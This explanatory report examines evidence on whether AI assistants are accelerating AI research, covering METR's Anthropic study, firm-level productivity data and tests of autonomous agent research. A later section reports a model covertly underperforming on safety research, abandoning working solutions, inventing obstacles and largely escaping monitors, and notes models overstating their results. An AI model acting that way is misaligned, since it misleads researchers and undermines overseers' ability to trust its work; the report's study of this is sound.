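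Young code can be badly documented too. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published research scripts in the programming language R, in which 74 percent failed on the first run in a clean environment and 56 percent still failed after automatic repairs. Engineers at a frontier lab probably do better, but a researcher has little reason to write tests or explanations for an experiment they expect to throw away next week, which leaves an agent with less to learn from.

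The greater difficulty is that a new experiment has no known correct result. In one of the scientific projects, agents rewrote existing methods in bayesm, a statistics package, and people could compare the results with those of the old program. The agents also added new methods, but the first versions gave believable but wrong results, and it took further statistical tests to expose the defects. Speeding up a lab's existing training code is like the rewrite, so agents could take over much of that work fairly soon. Testing a new training idea is more like adding a new method, and working out whether to believe the result may take up much of the time researchers save on coding.

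## Whether heavy use has made AI research faster

Staff at the frontier labs now hand much of their work to AI research assistants and merge far more code than they used to. If this speeds up AI research, the labs' models should be improving sooner than they otherwise would. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of this question, is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Outside the labs, researchers have mostly found much smaller gains.

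### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz, but didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

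Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

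The evidence that readers can see comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track two years of progress, because the early models fail nearly all of it or the later ones pass nearly all of it. The index gets around this by using many tests at once. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the values that best fit all the scores:

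expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model three units above it should score 95 percent.

The curve is nearly flat at the top, so when models have almost solved a test, a rise from 95 to 98 percent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 72 percent. A handful of badly written questions can then greatly change a model's estimated capability. METR warned that Anthropic's tests are increasingly close to this point. The result also depends on the assumed spread of difficulty among the tasks, and most of the assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

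| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the overall uncertainty, and at its low end there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

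METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better one.

### One jump or a faster trend

The models Anthropic has released are consistent with one large jump and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line, which rose about 13.6 points a year, so it arrived roughly five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only about one point above the line.

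The unreleased models make a single jump seem less likely. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them, putting them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz reports that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. After a single jump, the estimate would have fallen as more models arrived.

The baseline may still be a problem, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster. When Mythos Preview came out, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have just caught up with its rivals, or that the result was a fluke. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power on the model, which would bring progress forward at a pace it couldn't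 sustain. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration since October 2025.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff don't agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

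Even if the estimate is right, AI accounts for only part of the doubling. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional unit, Anthropic would make 1.2 units without it, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.3 with the all-developer figure of 1.4, and about 2.1 if the true acceleration is threefold.

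METR also thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI explains the later pace, whatever caused the first rise must have faded, or at least stopped adding to the pace, while help from AI grew to take its place. This is possible, since a new training method, for instance, might bring easy improvements for a year and then stop producing them.

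AI progress has sped up before for a reason other than the use of AI research assistants. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models learned to work through a problem before answering, which improved their results. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's estimate has the same limitation.

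For now, METR mainly describes people doing research with AI's help. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence starts from the same finding.

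### What readers can't check

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

The estimates of algorithmic progress are a particular loss, because the public index doesn't separate better methods from more computing power. METR helps by saying that growth in training compute didn't speed up, but readers can't see how much more efficient Anthropic's methods became or which stage of training improved. As Cotra notes, they also can't see why METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Nor can they judge whether METR searched thoroughly for bottlenecks.

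Publishing the full evidence would let other people debate the estimate, but it might not settle these questions. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. A more lasting problem is that METR needs the labs' permission to do such studies, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

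In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. The public summary was accurate, but most readers would have pictured a smaller speedup.

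Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed this early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. That isn't certain, because METR compared the present pace with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much could have been higher than that.

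### Anthropic's measures of its own work

Anthropic's other published numbers measure how the work is done, and they have risen much faster than the pace of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February.

Leading a piece of work is a much higher standard than writing its code. Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged production code in May, so an engineer can have Claude write nearly all the code and still count as leading the work. The 26 percent figure is therefore more interesting than the share of code, but it also depends more on judgement, since someone has to decide who led each piece of work. If many projects were just below the threshold in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all above it at once, and the share would have jumped even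 though people's daily work had changed only a little.

If a rise from 1 to 26 percent in seven months followed an S-curve like the ones that fit the spread of coding tools, it would reach 90 percent in a little over six more months. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. Two data points are very little to fit a curve to, especially when one is only an upper limit.

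The share also would not translate directly into speed. If the 26 percent refers to working time, handing those projects to Claude would let people do at most about 1.35 times as much as before, even if the projects now need no human time. People presumably still check Claude's work, which would make the gain smaller. So if AI has come close to doubling Anthropic's pace, most of the gain must come from work that people still lead.

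The staff's own estimates are higher. The median answer in the March 2026 poll was a fourfold gain in productivity. The roughly 12-fold figure Cotra cites is an average from informal polls in October, in which staff rated the most capable internal model with emoji reactions on Slack. These figures don't show that productivity tripled in seven months, because the questions and methods differed and an open vote in a chat channel probably attracts the people with the most striking answers. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

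METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the survey had covered only 16 people, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated, as they were in its early-2025 trial of developers.

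The polls could be roughly right and still be consistent with research moving at twice its earlier pace. Researchers who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

### What happened at 718 ordinary firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the largest study of finished software outside the labs, finds almost none of this acceleration. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that helps other companies analyse their engineers' work. The records cover about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar entries and logs of AI use, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

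Chen and Stratton used the same staggered design as He and colleagues' study of a single company, but compared whole firms instead of developers. They argue that when a firm adopted the tools depended largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which probably had little to do with how fast it was growing. If well-run firms approve tools faster and also improve faster for other reasons, the estimates will be too high.

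Coding agents raised the lines of code engineers added by 30 percent and the number of pull requests by 23 percent. The increases from older assistants, which suggest code as people type, were smaller, at 12 and 5 percent, and both could be due to chance.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues that engineers resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. Engineers resolve an issue when its code goes into use. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The number of completed projects and major features didn't clearly rise either.

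This could happen if engineers were putting more work into each issue. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for an issue and found no sign that issues were becoming more time-consuming. The firms hadn't used the gains to cut staff either. Agents had no measurable effect on total employment, although the estimate for engineers alone is too imprecise to rule out a drop of up to 13.8 percent.

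Code review accounted for much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The longer discussions suggest that at least some of the additional code was worse or harder to understand. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output avoided some of this extra review work by letting nearly a third of pull requests merge without human review. Most firms in the larger study may have been less willing to do that.

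The figures understate the agents' effect on the people who use them, because Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool. If 60 percent of engineers used the agents and the rest were unaffected, a firm-wide increase of 30 percent in code would mean an increase of 50 percent per user. But the upper limit on the increase in finished work would rise only from 12 to 20 percent, so the gap between code and finished work would remain.

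Anthropic found a similar gap in a randomised trial with social scientists. Those with AI help started more projects, but they didn't submit or post more papers. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons of researchers who use AI with those who don't, because it keeps the keenest researchers from clustering in one group. Still, a social science paper often takes more than a year, so some of the extra projects may become papers later. Others may never be finished, since AI assistants help most with starting a project.

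### When agents do the research themselves

None of these studies tested whether AI could do research without much human direction. Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026, as described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

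The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Most human researchers trying to find a better training method on a fixed budget would also make little progress. It would be fairer to compare the models with the typical research project, published or not. But the overstated reports are a serious weakness either way, because someone at a lab has to check which results are real before building on them. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

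Kirgis and colleagues tested a different part of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published work on. The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be strict with work that departs from their own approach. But the result fits the division of labour at Anthropic, where Claude can build almost anything but people mostly decide what is worth building and whether to believe the outcome.

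METR found the same weakness in newer models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models' progress on some tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

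One likely reason for the gap in judgement is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once. Nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction, because the lab may need months to learn whether it was a good one, and by then it will have changed many other things. METR tested public models, and the labs have stronger ones, so the gap may already be narrower inside the labs than these tests suggest.

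### An assistant that quietly does worse work

People who use an AI research assistant may have to check for deliberate underperformance as well as the ordinary failures of any tool. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

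OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The gap was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

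An open refusal would have done the researchers very little harm, since they could have given the task to a person or another model. Covert underperformance can send a project in the wrong direction. If an agent reports that a method doesn't work, a researcher may drop the idea and never find out that the agent gave up early. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so it is hard to know how many past results it affected.

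Earlier developer tools failed in ways unrelated to their users' aims. FindBugs gave Google's engineers many useless warnings, but it did so on every project, and engineers could learn which ones to ignore. An assistant whose effort depends on the subject is harder to judge, because good work on one project doesn't show that it will do as well on the next. A lab that measured its productivity gain on ordinary capabilities research would also overestimate the gain on safety research, where it may most need reliable results. The finding covers only one model and certain kinds of task, so it doesn't cast doubt on everything that agents produce. But a lab may have to keep repeating some experiments by hand, or with a different model, to find out whether its assistant is withholding effort.

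### Whether the results conflict

Differences in the amount of extra code explain much of the gap between a lab that doubles its pace and 718 firms that can't show a 12 percent gain. Kwa's formula for researchers' output implies that 30 percent more code raises output by about 9 percent if coding used to take a third of the time, and by 14 percent if it took half. The first figure is below Chen and Stratton's ceiling and the second is just above it. For Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, the formula gives 2 and 2.8 times the output under the same two assumptions. Both results could therefore follow from the same rule, with Anthropic's staff using AI far more heavily.

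The agreement is weaker than it appears because the formula doesn't account for the quality of the extra code, and Chen and Stratton found signs that reviewers had more objections. Kwa's colleagues at METR had a similar doubt about the quality of Anthropic's code.

The two studies also cover different periods. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many of the firms had been using agents for only a short time. METR's estimate describes October 2026, when Anthropic's staff had internal models that no customer could buy. Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace. A study of Chen and Stratton's firms a year later might find a larger effect, although the firms would need better ways of reviewing code as well as better models.

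Review may also cause less delay in a lab. A bank can't release a payments system until somebody has vouched for the code, but a researcher can run a rough experiment and throw away the program the next day. Other people have to check promising results carefully, but most experiments never get that far. Researchers do have to wait for chips, though. OpenAI's researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each while their use of AI rose more than a hundredfold, a gain much closer to those at ordinary firms than to those reported in the staff polls.

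The agents' failed attempts at independent research don't contradict METR's estimate either. An agent that has poor ideas but can build an experiment in an hour is still very useful to a researcher with good ones. These failures are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people, because someone would still have to supply the ideas and throw out the bad results.

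The index may not measure what people mean by AI progress. It rises when models get better at tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks AI helps most with, because agents can write new exercises, check the solutions and train on them repeatedly. A lab could therefore double its pace on the index while its models' judgement improved no faster than before. METR itself says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain. The social scientists' research would likewise have looked faster if measured by the number of projects started.

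A fairer comparison would use the same kind of measure on both sides. Anthropic could publish how many of its experiments lead to a change in the next model, and how much human time each change takes, for the years before and after it adopted agents. Those numbers would resemble Chen and Stratton's count of resolved issues and reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than the evidence it redacted.
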